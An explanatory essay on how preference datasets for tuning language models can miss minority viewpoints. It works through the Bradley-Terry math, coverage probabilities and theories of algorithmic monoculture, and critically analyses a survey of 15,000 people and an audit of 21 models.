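# Getting diverse viewpoints into alignment data, and whether using many models provides them

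## How preference data are made and where viewpoints drop out

A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with several responses, in which someone has marked the response they prefer. Developers use these datasets to tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give replies closer to what people want. Language models usually write the responses, so people's choices can only express differences that the models have already produced. This limit matters most for pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models serve people whose values conflict.

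### From a prompt to a tuned model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the classic procedure, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they optimize the language model to earn higher scores.

To collect preferences, a project has one or more models write a candidate set of usually two to four responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the best. Most projects generate the responses by temperature sampling, which draws each one independently and uses a setting called the temperature to control how random the choice of words is.

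To get from picks to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from pairwise contests, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The predicted choice between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts, one for the response's stance (the value or viewpoint it expresses) and one for its wording, length and tone. If A and B take the same stance, the stance parts cancel, and the annotator's pick provides information only about wording, length and tone.

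Developers can tune a model on this material in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses, which in preference data are the ones annotators chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a reward model or another judge scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every response gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

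None of this was a problem in the early years of preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style, of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Candidate responses that vary only in style are good enough for teaching style. They become a problem when developers want the same data to reflect people's values.

### A wish that no choice can reveal

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that speaks to their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while others would like a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time"). A developer who wants to serve both groups uses the standard method of sampling responses from a model and asking people to choose between them. If the model hardly ever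 writes the religious reply, the dataset will contain almost no comparisons between the two, and no tuning method can recover the preference from it.

This can happen even when the model is capable of writing the religious reply. If one in fifty of its replies is religious, four independent draws will include at least one religious reply only about 8% of the time.

In the other 92% of cases, the record is arguably worse than no record, because it can mislead. A religious annotator who sees four secular condolences still has to pick one, and perhaps picks the gentlest. The dataset then contains a vote for a gentle secular reply, identical to the vote of a secular annotator who got what they wanted. Hiring ten times as many annotators adds more votes of the same kind. Some projects also ask annotators to explain their choice, and they might say there that they wanted a religious reply, but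 standard DPO and reward-model training use only the comparison.

Survey researchers have known for decades about a similar problem: the answers a poll offers affect its results. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey but is offered only an apple or a banana. You can't tell from their choice that they wanted a mamey.

### People, models and responses

Preference data can vary in who judges the responses, which models write them, and how much the responses in each candidate set differ. Variety in one of these does not guarantee variety in the others. A panel that matches the population in age, religion and region can still only choose among secular condolences if all four candidates are secular. Using models from ten companies may not fix this, because each may write a secular condolence. A single model can supply both secular and religious condolences if asked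 for both at once, which is the idea behind negatively-correlated sampling. But candidates with different viewpoints are of little use if all the judges think alike.

Existing preference datasets are designed for different kinds of variety. PRISM, which recorded the choices of 1,500 people among responses from 21 models, was designed for variety in the people and the models. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment also built variety into the responses.

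Viewpoints can also drop out later, even when the comparisons record a disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that methods like RLHF fit an "average" preference and treat the variation between people as noise. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the secular condolence and 40% the religious one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the secular reply a score about 0.4 higher. Training that simply maximizes the score will produce the secular reply for everybody, including the 40% who preferred the religious one. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for straying far from the original model. In a Stanford lecture, *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) gives the small example of tuned models that answer 7 virtually every time they are asked for a random number, because annotators find it the most random-looking.

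A varied set of candidate responses is necessary for learning that people disagree, but it does not guarantee that the tuned model will handle the disagreement sensibly.

### Surface form and stance

Two responses can look very different and take the same view. For example, a user writes that their sister wants them to quit their job and look after their mother. One model replies: "Your career matters too. Talk with your sister about sharing the cost of a carer." Another replies: "Options: hire help, split the weekends, keep the job." The replies differ in surface form (wording, length, layout and style) but share a stance, since both assume the user should keep working. Changing a few words of the first reply would reverse its advice while leaving most of the text the same: "Your mother matters most. Talk with your sister about sharing the cost of leaving work."

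A measure that counts shared words would classify the two long replies as near-duplicates and the short one as the outlier. This is backwards for a preference dataset about values, so any claim that responses are "diverse" needs to specify how they differ.

In practice, wording can vary without stance varying, and vice versa, so variety in wording is not a reliable measure of variety in stance. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model output, cites work on stories that differ in vocabulary but have highly redundant plot elements. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) suspect that attempts to widen output by prompting or further tuning may likewise produce surface variety that isn't grounded in the experience that makes people's views differ. Computer code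 seems to show the opposite pattern. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), AI assistance can standardize programmers' technical conventions while their underlying strategies stay varied, though the balance probably depends on the setting.

### The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions

To check whether a candidate set varies in stance, researchers need a list of stances to look for. Much of the evidence on preference data uses two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running global survey of people's values. Answers to the survey vary mainly along these two axes.

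One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and inherited belief, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and openness to social change. The two condolences differ on this axis. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If a student is torn between accountancy and music, a reply based on survival values might be "take the qualification that will always pay the rent", while one based on self-expression values might be "do the work that feels like yours". The axes are separate, so a reply can be devout and still encourage the student to choose music.

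Two axes leave out a lot, including party politics and views on gender roles. Zhang and colleagues concede this but argue that two axes are enough to establish a negative result. If a dataset cannot teach a model even these broad, well-documented differences, it is unlikely to teach finer ones. But a candidate set that covers all four ends of the two axes may still miss the disagreement that matters for a given prompt.

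### Three senses of pluralism

How a developer should handle varied preferences depends on the kind of pluralism they want. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds, and their definitions are now standard in the field. The trolley problem illustrates how they differ. A utilitarian would divert the runaway trolley to save more lives, while a deontologist might refuse to do the harm that diverting it involves.

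An Overton-pluralistic model gives both answers in one response. It is named after the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The window for a prompt is the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and if they choose badly, the model presents fringe claims as equal to sound ones.

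A steerably pluralistic model faithfully gives a deontologist's answer when the user asks for one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classifies personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, since it steers a model to one user's values. The known risk is that the model will stereotype the people in a group if a developer defines the group too broadly.

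A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a specified population would. If 70% of a country's people would divert the trolley, the model recommends diverting it in about 70% of its responses. This approach suits simulations and survey pilots, but someone has to specify the population, and the model reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

Tuning affects the three kinds of pluralism differently. Sorensen's lecture reports that current tuning after pretraining increases Overton pluralism, because people tend to like balanced replies, and often reduces distributional pluralism, because maximizing a score concentrates the model on a few responses. The lecture describes the effect on steering as mixed, but *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), the dissertation on which much of the lecture is based,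 found that instruction tuning harms models' ability to steer towards subjective judgments.

Dhingra distinguishes variety across responses from several perspectives inside one response, and observes that current models favour the latter. If four candidate condolences each mention both prayer and patience, a person who wants only the religious comfort, or only the secular, can't signal that by choosing among them. A set of individually balanced responses can therefore reveal as little about preferred stance as a set of responses that all take the same side. Developers need candidate responses that differ from one another in viewpoint, whichever kind of pluralism they aim for.

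### The term "algorithmic monoculture"

"Algorithmic monoculture" is the usual name for the worry that different models would fill a candidate set with the same stance. The term used to have a narrower meaning.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. The paper shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order, and each may rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the runner-up on the same list, whereas an independent ranking would have given it a new assessment of the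 remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some better-than-human algorithm that each firm does best to adopt but that leaves both worse off than if neither had adopted it.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) explicitly widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar because they share components such as training data. They also shifted attention to the people affected by these systems. Their measure divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two firms each reject half of the same applicants independently, we would expect both to reject a quarter of them. If 40% are rejected by both, the ratio is 1.6. In their experiments, sharing training data consistently raised this ratio. Building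 on the same underlying model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it, so a shared model does not by itself determine how alike two systems will be.

With chatbots, "monoculture" came to describe text. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use it for a single model whose output is less varied than the human writing it learned from. They compared reviews of 742 books and found that human reviewers' average sentiment ranged from very negative to very positive, while the reviews from the chat version of Llama 2 were overwhelmingly positive. Zhang and colleagues say they use "algorithmic monoculture" broadly, to mean many language models yielding the same outcomes. The older meaning is still in use. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for instance, is about keeping individually accurate predictors from making the same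 errors.

Calling models a "monoculture" in the loose sense implies that they agree more than some baseline, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Suppose two models each answer 80% of test questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of being right on each of the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 80% and their errors on each question are still independent, but they now match on 76% of questions. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in this way across 72 models and some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared.

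Their other experiment gives a reason not to dismiss the excess agreement. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, it became indistinguishable from noise, but it returned as they added other developers' models to the comparison. When the models being compared are similar, the mistakes they share make questions look hard. A prompt about grief has no answer key, so researchers often compare models with people instead, and the result depends on which people they pick.

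Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that strict monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Much of their argument depends on the fact that in hiring, the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms the firms use. Candidate sets have no such limit and look more like their example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. They concede that strict monoculture would probably exclude more people in the film awards case.

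The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling also closely fits preference data. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and learn only about the option they pick. When everyone shares the same information, early bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Over a long enough run, this happens more often than when several separate groups learn independently. Similarly, if a stance never enters a candidate set, nobody can choose it, so nobody learns who would have. Hedden and Raghavan add that one system that pools the information of many can do as well as the many, and sometimes better. If that holds for text, the number of models used to generate a candidate set matters less than whether something makes the responses differ.

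## Theory of when more models widen a set of responses

Adding models widens a set of candidate responses only if the models differ. Simple probability shows that a missing stance reaches annotators only if some of the models take it fairly often. Making responses less alike on average is much easier, because different writing habits are enough.

### The chance that a stance appears

Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes a traditional stance in 4% of its responses to a prompt. Any one response misses the stance 96% of the time, and four independent responses all miss it about 85% of the time (0.96 multiplied by itself four times). Coverage, the chance that the set contains at least one traditional response, is the remaining 15%. With n independent responses and a chance p for each,

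coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The number of models does not appear in this formula. If a developer draws the four responses from 21 models that each have the same 4% chance, the result is still 15%, however differently the models write.

Extra models help when they take a stance at different rates. If one of the 21 models always took the traditional stance and the other 20 stayed at 4%, a response from a randomly picked model would be traditional about 8.6% of the time, and coverage would rise to about 30%. The whole gain comes from that one model, so a developer who knew which it was could take one of the four responses from it and raise coverage to 100%.

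To reach 60% with independent draws, each response would need about a 20% chance of taking the traditional stance, which would require four of the 21 models to always take it. Annotators could instead be shown more responses, but at 4% each it takes 23 responses to reach 60%, and people can't compare that many. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice to offer at most seven options, and seven responses at 4% each give only 25% coverage.

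These figures assume that the 4% holds on every prompt. Suppose instead that a model always gives a traditional response on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. Four draws from it cover the stance on only 4% of prompts, and a second model whose traditional responses fall on different prompts would double that to 8%. So models with the same average rate can complement each other. But whichever models the developer picks, coverage can't exceed the sum of the four responses' chances of being traditional, which is 16% if each has a 4% chance.

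### Choosing the responses together

Two events are negatively correlated when they happen together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a model's condolence replies are religious half the time and secular otherwise. Two independent replies will both be secular a quarter of the time. If the model instead writes the two replies together, making one religious and one secular, every pair contains a religious reply, even though each reply is still religious half the time.

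Avoiding repeats in this way does little for a rare stance. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, four independent draws include a traditional response 15% of the time. Eliminating repeats could raise that coverage only to 16%, because two traditional responses seldom land in the same set. Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 15% to 60% in coverage of traditional values when they replaced independent draws with a prompt asking one model for four responses with diverse values. Even with no repeats, 60% coverage requires an average chance of at least 15% per response, so their prompt probably made traditional responses more common as well as spreading them out. However, traditional responses may cluster on a few prompts. In the extreme case, the original rate could have been as high as 15%, and spreading alone would be enough to produce the rise.

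Joint selection can raise the rate of a rare stance because a penalty on similarity counts mostly against the common one. Determinantal point processes, which Zhang and colleagues name as a relative of their method, show how this works. Physicists introduced them to model fermions, particles that cannot share a state. In such a process, according to *A determinantal point process for column subset selection* (2018), the chance that a random set includes both item i and item j is

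P(i and j) = P(i) × P(j) − K(i, j)²,

where K(i, j) is larger for more similar items. If two secular condolences each have a 50% chance of inclusion and K is 0.4, they appear together 9% of the time instead of 25%. The subtracted term is a square, so it is never negative. As *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) points out, these processes cannot make items appear together more often than independence would.

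A determinantal process with a fixed set size picks each possible set with probability proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is close to zero when they are nearly the same. Suppose a developer has 25 draft condolences, 24 secular and one religious. Any two secular drafts have a similarity of 0.9, and the religious draft has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. A set of four drafts picked uniformly at random includes the religious one 16% of the time, while a set of four picked by the determinantal process includes it about 57% of the time.

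This depends on what the similarity score measures. If the religious draft is worded so much like the others that it also scores 0.9, the process won't favour it, and coverage falls back to 16%. The drafts also have to include a religious one. If each of 25 independent drafts has a 4% chance of being religious, there is about a 36% chance that none of them is.

Language models can do something similar without determinants. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared drawing responses independently with asking for them all in one pass and with asking for them one at a time while showing the model the earlier ones. The last two methods gave more varied responses of comparable quality. The study measured variety in wording and in the flow of computation, so its result does not show that the responses also varied in values.

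Zhang and colleagues also loosely compare their method to electing a committee. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) sets a minimum standard for filling k seats when each of n voters approves of some of the candidates. If at least n/k voters all approve of the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one of them approves of. If four candidate responses are the committee and 100 users are the voters, n/k is 25. A set of four secular condolences would then fail the standard if 25 users all approved of a certain religious condolence and none of them approved of any in the set. The standard guarantees nothing to a group of 15. Under independent sampling, whether a stance appears depends on how often models write it, not on how many people want it.

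### What a comparison can teach

A stance in a candidate set is useful only if annotators' choices reveal something about it. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that a choice between two responses with the same stance reveals nothing about that stance, because the stance terms in their rewards (the responses' scores) cancel and leave only the style terms. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall had already treated scores as sums of features in this way in 1973, two decades after Bradley and Terry's original paper.

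In a hypothetical example, three annotators give a religious reply stance rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and all three give a secular reply 0. They all give a gentle reply a style reward of 1 and a blunt reply 0.

| Stance reward for a religious reply | Chance of preferring gentle secular to blunt secular | Chance of preferring blunt religious to gentle secular |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
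| −3 | 73% | 2% |

The mixed comparison quickly reveals differences between the three annotators that would not show up in the comparison between two secular replies, even if each annotator repeated that comparison a thousand times.

The same problem remains when annotators choose among four responses. In the usual extension of Bradley-Terry, the probability of picking a response is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. A stance term shared by all four multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels.

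Zhu and colleagues bound the estimation error when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The bound depends on how the features of the two responses in each pair differ. In one of their examples, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1). If the first number stands for "secular" and the second for "gentle", comparing these responses provides no information about the weight on "secular".

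By the same reasoning, even a small amount of variety is useful. If each response has an independent 4% chance of being traditional, about 8% of pairs mix a traditional response with another kind. A dataset of 10,000 pairs then contains roughly 770 that are informative about the stance. Learning the stance's value to a given precision takes about 13 times as many labels as if every pair were mixed, which is expensive but possible. At a 0.5% chance, only 1% of pairs are mixed. By contrast, if 60% of candidate sets contain exactly one traditional response out of four, 30% of all pairs are mixed.

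Candidate sets must contain a mix of viewpoints. If half the prompts in a dataset have four religious responses each and the other half have four secular ones, the dataset is balanced overall but contains no comparison between the two stances. Adding 10 to the reward of every religious response would not change any predicted preference within these sets. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general rule that learned rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

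*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) turns this into a measure called connectivity, and proves that its guarantee on a reward model's accuracy weakens as connectivity falls. The paper also reports tests of simple reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, after training on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Two datasets focused on safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third, SHP, had much higher connectivity to the test data and gave 78%, even though its responses were less clearly separated in reward. This is only weak support for the role of connectivity, since the safety dataset with lower connectivity did slightly better than the other. Connectivity is also not enough if annotators barely care about the difference between responses, and in simulations, improving it did not help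 when the gaps in reward were too small.

Bradley-Terry can still fit under joint sampling, where a model writes the responses together. Pukdee and colleagues show that it always fits when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Jointly written responses are not independent, but independence is sufficient rather than necessary. If annotators' choices follow a single set of rewards, the probability of sampling each pair cancels out, and Bradley-Terry still fits. If annotators disagree, their pooled choices may not fit any single set of rewards. Training then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to the pairs that appear most often, so the choice of candidates affects the average that the reward model learns.

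According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, "Only differences of rewards are supervised". A reward model trained only on secular pairs will still output a score for a religious reply, but that score comes from the model's earlier training and from style features the reply shares with the training responses, not from annotators' views on religion. This applies directly to datasets about values, since Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

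Selecting prompts by how strongly preferences vary can also mislead developers. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that models learned faster, and ended with a lower training error, on the half of prompts with the most variance. But the variance can come from differences in style. Four secular condolences, two graceful and two clumsy, could score high on such a measure, but comparing them wouldn't show who wanted a religious one.

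### Average dissimilarity in a mixture of models

Measuring coverage requires a list of stances to look for. A common alternative is the average difference between pairs of responses, often computed as one minus their embedding similarity. Adding models almost always improves this score.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, a study that mixes models to imitate YouTube comment threads, derive the formula. Let w(k) be the share of responses that come from model k, and d(k, l) the expected dissimilarity between a response from model k and one from model l. The expected dissimilarity of two responses from the mixture is

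D = sum over all k and l of w(k) × w(l) × d(k, l).

With K models in equal shares, two random responses come from the same model with probability 1/K. If every model has the same internal dissimilarity and every pair of models is equally far apart, then

D = (1/K) × within + (1 − 1/K) × between.

Suppose two responses differ by 0.20 on average when they come from the same model and by 0.25 when they come from different models. If each response is drawn at random from a pool of models, the average difference is 0.20 with one model, 0.225 with two, 0.2375 with four and about 0.248 with 21. The limit is 0.25, so four models already provide three quarters of the possible gain. If the four responses in a candidate set come from four different models, the average reaches 0.25, and a pool of 21 such models cannot improve on that.

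None of this has to change coverage. The 0.05 gap could come entirely from one model using more bullet points and another writing longer sentences, while every model still gives a traditional response 4% of the time. Coverage can also change while average dissimilarity barely does. Replacing one of four secular condolences with a religious one changes three of the six pairs. If the dissimilarity of each of those pairs rises by 0.02, the set's average rises by only 0.01, even though the set now includes a religious stance it lacked before.

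Tripto and colleagues prove a more general result under an assumption they call model separation. Any two different models must have an average similarity of at most some number ρ, and every model's responses must have an average similarity to one another of at least ρ + ε, where ε is positive. In the example above, ρ is 0.75 and ε is 0.05. Their Theorem 1 then states that

D ≥ (weighted average of the models' own dissimilarities) + (1 − sum of w(k)²) × ε.

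The bracket with the squared shares measures how evenly the developer spreads responses across models. With four equal shares, it is 0.75, which again gives 0.2375. If one model writes 85% of the responses and three others write 5% each, the bracket falls to 0.27 and most of the gain disappears.

If, as the theory assumes, responses from the same model are more alike than responses from different models, mixing models must raise the average dissimilarity. Whether real models behave this way, and in which features, is an open question. Tripto and colleagues found such a pattern in a preliminary check, using embeddings that can pick up topic and phrasing as well as stance.

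The team notes that Theorem 1 compares the mixture with the average of its models. The mixture can still be less varied than its most varied model. Suppose model A gives one of two unrelated answers at random, so its dissimilarity is 0.50, and model B always gives the same answer, so its dissimilarity is 0. If B's answer is 0.55 away from each of A's, the separation assumption holds with ε = 0.05. An equal mixture has a dissimilarity of 0.40, which is above the average of 0.25 but below A's 0.50. A developer who has an unusually varied model can therefore lose variety by mixing in repetitive ones.

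Their Theorem 2 covers mixtures in which each model also writes to an assigned aspect, such as a topic or a tone. It also claims that a plain mixture, without assigned aspects, is at least as varied as the most varied single model. The example of A and B shows that this does not follow from model separation, and the theorem's extra assumptions don't help because they concern only responses written to an aspect. The theorem does prove that a mixture with assigned aspects is more varied than the most varied single model, but only by assuming that a model confined to one aspect is at least as varied as the most varied unconfined model. For example, a model told to write only jokes would have to vary at least as much as any model free to write anything.

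## A survey of 15,000 people paired with 21 models

Whether a pool of models can supply a missing viewpoint depends on how often the viewpoint appears in each model's responses, and its absence matters only if people want it. Zhang and colleagues measured both by asking 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that differed in values, then examining which values appeared when 21 language models answered the same prompts freely.

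### Choosing which values to test

The team began with an exploratory study on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on each other's. Remesh recruited about 200 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The team had picked four value dimensions from earlier research: the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles and family. Participants judged ready-made responses to ten prompts and could describe a better response if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the response they wanted, and the team coded the values in it.

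The written responses let participants raise values that the team hadn't thought of, which a multiple-choice survey can't do. Preferences varied most on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, so the main survey concentrated on them. The samples were small and unrepresentative, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they may have missed other relevant values.

### What the main survey asked

The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American one also matched it on race. The team had prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw a random 20 of them and picked one of four responses to each. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India, half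 the participants read it in Hindi and half in English.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all four responses to each prompt. One was its default reply, given only the instruction to answer in two or three sentences. For the other three, the team asked Llama for short answers reflecting different perspectives on one value dimension, then selected and labelled them by hand. Usually, one represented each end of the dimension and the third was balanced. Of the 60 prompts, 42 used an Inglehart-Welzel dimension.

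For the prompt "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional response says the user's mother "deserves your obedience and gratitude". The secular-rational response treats the conversation as a problem to solve by gathering information and weighing solutions. The balanced response recommends being open about one's feelings while respecting hers.

A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional choice 0. On the other axis, self-expression scored 1 and survival 0. A participant's position on each axis was the average over their choices, so someone who made two traditional choices, one balanced and one secular-rational would score 0.375.

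In all five countries the scores centred on roughly 0.5, with substantial numbers of people in each of the four quadrants that the two axes form. The countries' scores were similar, which is surprising because these axes are known for showing differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too mundane. The axes are based on World Values Survey questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, topics that rarely come up in everyday requests such as one for a packing list. If they are right, recruiting annotators from more countries will add little variety on these axes unless the prompts raise topics that divide those countries.

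### The popular fourth option

The scores leave out every choice of the default Llama response, which participants chose often. Someone picking at random from the four options would choose it 25% of the time.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default | Remaining choices per person on the two axes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 5.5 |
| Italy | 53% | 6.6 |
| France | 51% | 6.9 |
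| Brazil | 45% | 7.7 |
| India | 35% | 9.1 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned one of the two axes and that people chose the default equally often on all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly excluded the default because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so counting it would give one end of the axis two options and the other end one. When they counted it, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country stayed on the survival side. The traditional versus secular-rational axis remained balanced.

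Still, the main analysis discards most of Americans' choices, the ones in which they preferred a model's default response. If they liked the default's values, current models serve people better than the main analysis suggests. But they may have found it more useful, because the other three responses had to display a value as well as answer the prompt. For example, when the user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", the default agrees to chat, while the traditional response praises diligence and proposes a schedule. A very traditional person who wanted a chat might well pick the default.

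Some of the labels are also doubtful. One prompt asks for a social media post about a trip to Argentina, and the responses labelled "survival" and "self-expression" differ mostly in tone. The first calls the trip "a perfect blend of adventure and relaxation", while the second begins "My heart is still reeling". Another prompt, "What capabilities do you have?", has two secular-rational responses, a balanced one and no traditional one.

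The small number of remaining choices is a more serious problem. An American's position on each axis rests on two or three choices on average. If people picked at random among the three labelled responses, their averages would still scatter widely around 0.5, in much the same way in every country. So we can't tell from the spread of scores how much of the variation reflects stable differences between people, though it's implausible that they chose at random, given how much they differ in religion and politics. A better test would be whether someone who picks the traditional response to one prompt tends to pick it on others.

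### Auditing the models

The team gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen. (PRISM also used 21 models, but an older set.) Each model answered every prompt 20 times in free text, at a temperature of 1. Averaging across prompts, using one answer per prompt each time, gave 20 pairs of scores for each model.

A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with the balanced response that the survey participants had seen. It determined which of the two was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive. An answer scored 1 if it was the more secular-rational of the two and 0 if it was the more traditional. The judge compared each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards whichever text came first. If the verdicts conflicted, it used the one to which GPT-4o had given the higher probability,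 or recorded a tie if the probabilities were equal.

On the hand-labelled survey responses, the judge was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, depending on the language, and 88–91% of the time on the other axis.

In English, nearly all the scores from all 21 models fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. This is the paper's main evidence for an algorithmic monoculture, and the direction of the lean is hard to dispute. Its size is less certain, because the judge hardly ever gave a 0.5. A model whose every answer was very slightly more secular than the balanced response would score 1, the same as a model that dismissed religion in every answer, while a person who always chose the balanced response would score 0.5. Unlike the human scores, the model scores therefore exaggerate mild but consistent leanings. Zhang and colleagues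 let the judge declare ties more freely in their later training experiments, where they expected more comparisons between similar responses.

The prompts also contained no personal context. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their mother might mention their church or their therapist, and the model might adapt. The audit measures what models do without such cues. The survey participants judged replies to questions they hadn't asked, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might apply different criteria to their own prompts.

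### What the 41% figure means

The paper reports that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this number, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both axes.

For example, suppose the lowest model scores were 0.5 for secular-rational values and 0.55 for self-expression. A person who scored 0.7 and 0.6 would count as aligned, but one who scored 0.9 and 0.5 would not, despite being more secular than most. A person who scored 1 on both would count even if no model scored that high.

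The 41% figure doesn't measure whether people like what models write, because the calculation leaves out which responses they chose. They chose a model's default response between 35% and 61% of the time. The figure also doesn't mean that any one model suits 41% of people, since the lowest score on one axis can come from one model and the lowest on the other from another. Adding a model to the audit could only raise the percentage or leave it unchanged.

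The 41% figure is also close to what chance would produce. Suppose the lowest model scores are at or just below 0.5, roughly where the quadrant begins, and people pick at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular-rational response. With three counted choices on each axis, about 63% of people would average at least 0.5 on one axis, and about 40% would do so on both. With two to five choices per axis, the share who do so on both stays between 37% and 44%. A population with strong and stable values could also produce 41%, so the number by itself is weak evidence about how many people models fail to represent.

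### How often a set of four contains the missing stance

Coverage is more directly relevant to preference data, and it doesn't depend on the human scores. Zhang and colleagues checked how often four answers from the same model included at least one on the traditional side of the balanced response, or at least one on the survival side. Averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. The judge rarely declared ties, so even a slight lean towards tradition was enough to count, which makes the result more convincing.

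Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. If it misread one answer in five in each direction, 20% of answers from a model that never wrote anything traditional would still be labeled traditional, and at least 20% of its sets of four would seem to contain a traditional answer. The measured average was only 15%, so the judge must either have been more accurate on these answers than on the survey responses or have erred mostly towards calling things secular. Greater accuracy would strengthen the finding, while a lean towards secular would weaken it, and an overall accuracy rate doesn't show which happened.

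The team also tried a temperature of 0 and one between 0 and 1 (0.5 in the main text, 0.1 in the appendix), and found no consistent relationship between temperature and coverage. GPT-4o's four answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" illustrate why. Even at a temperature of 1, all four begin "Of course!" and ask what the user is thinking about or putting off. Llama's four answers vary more in wording (one calls procrastination "my specialty" and another calls it "a great excuse to chat"), but all four offer to chat.

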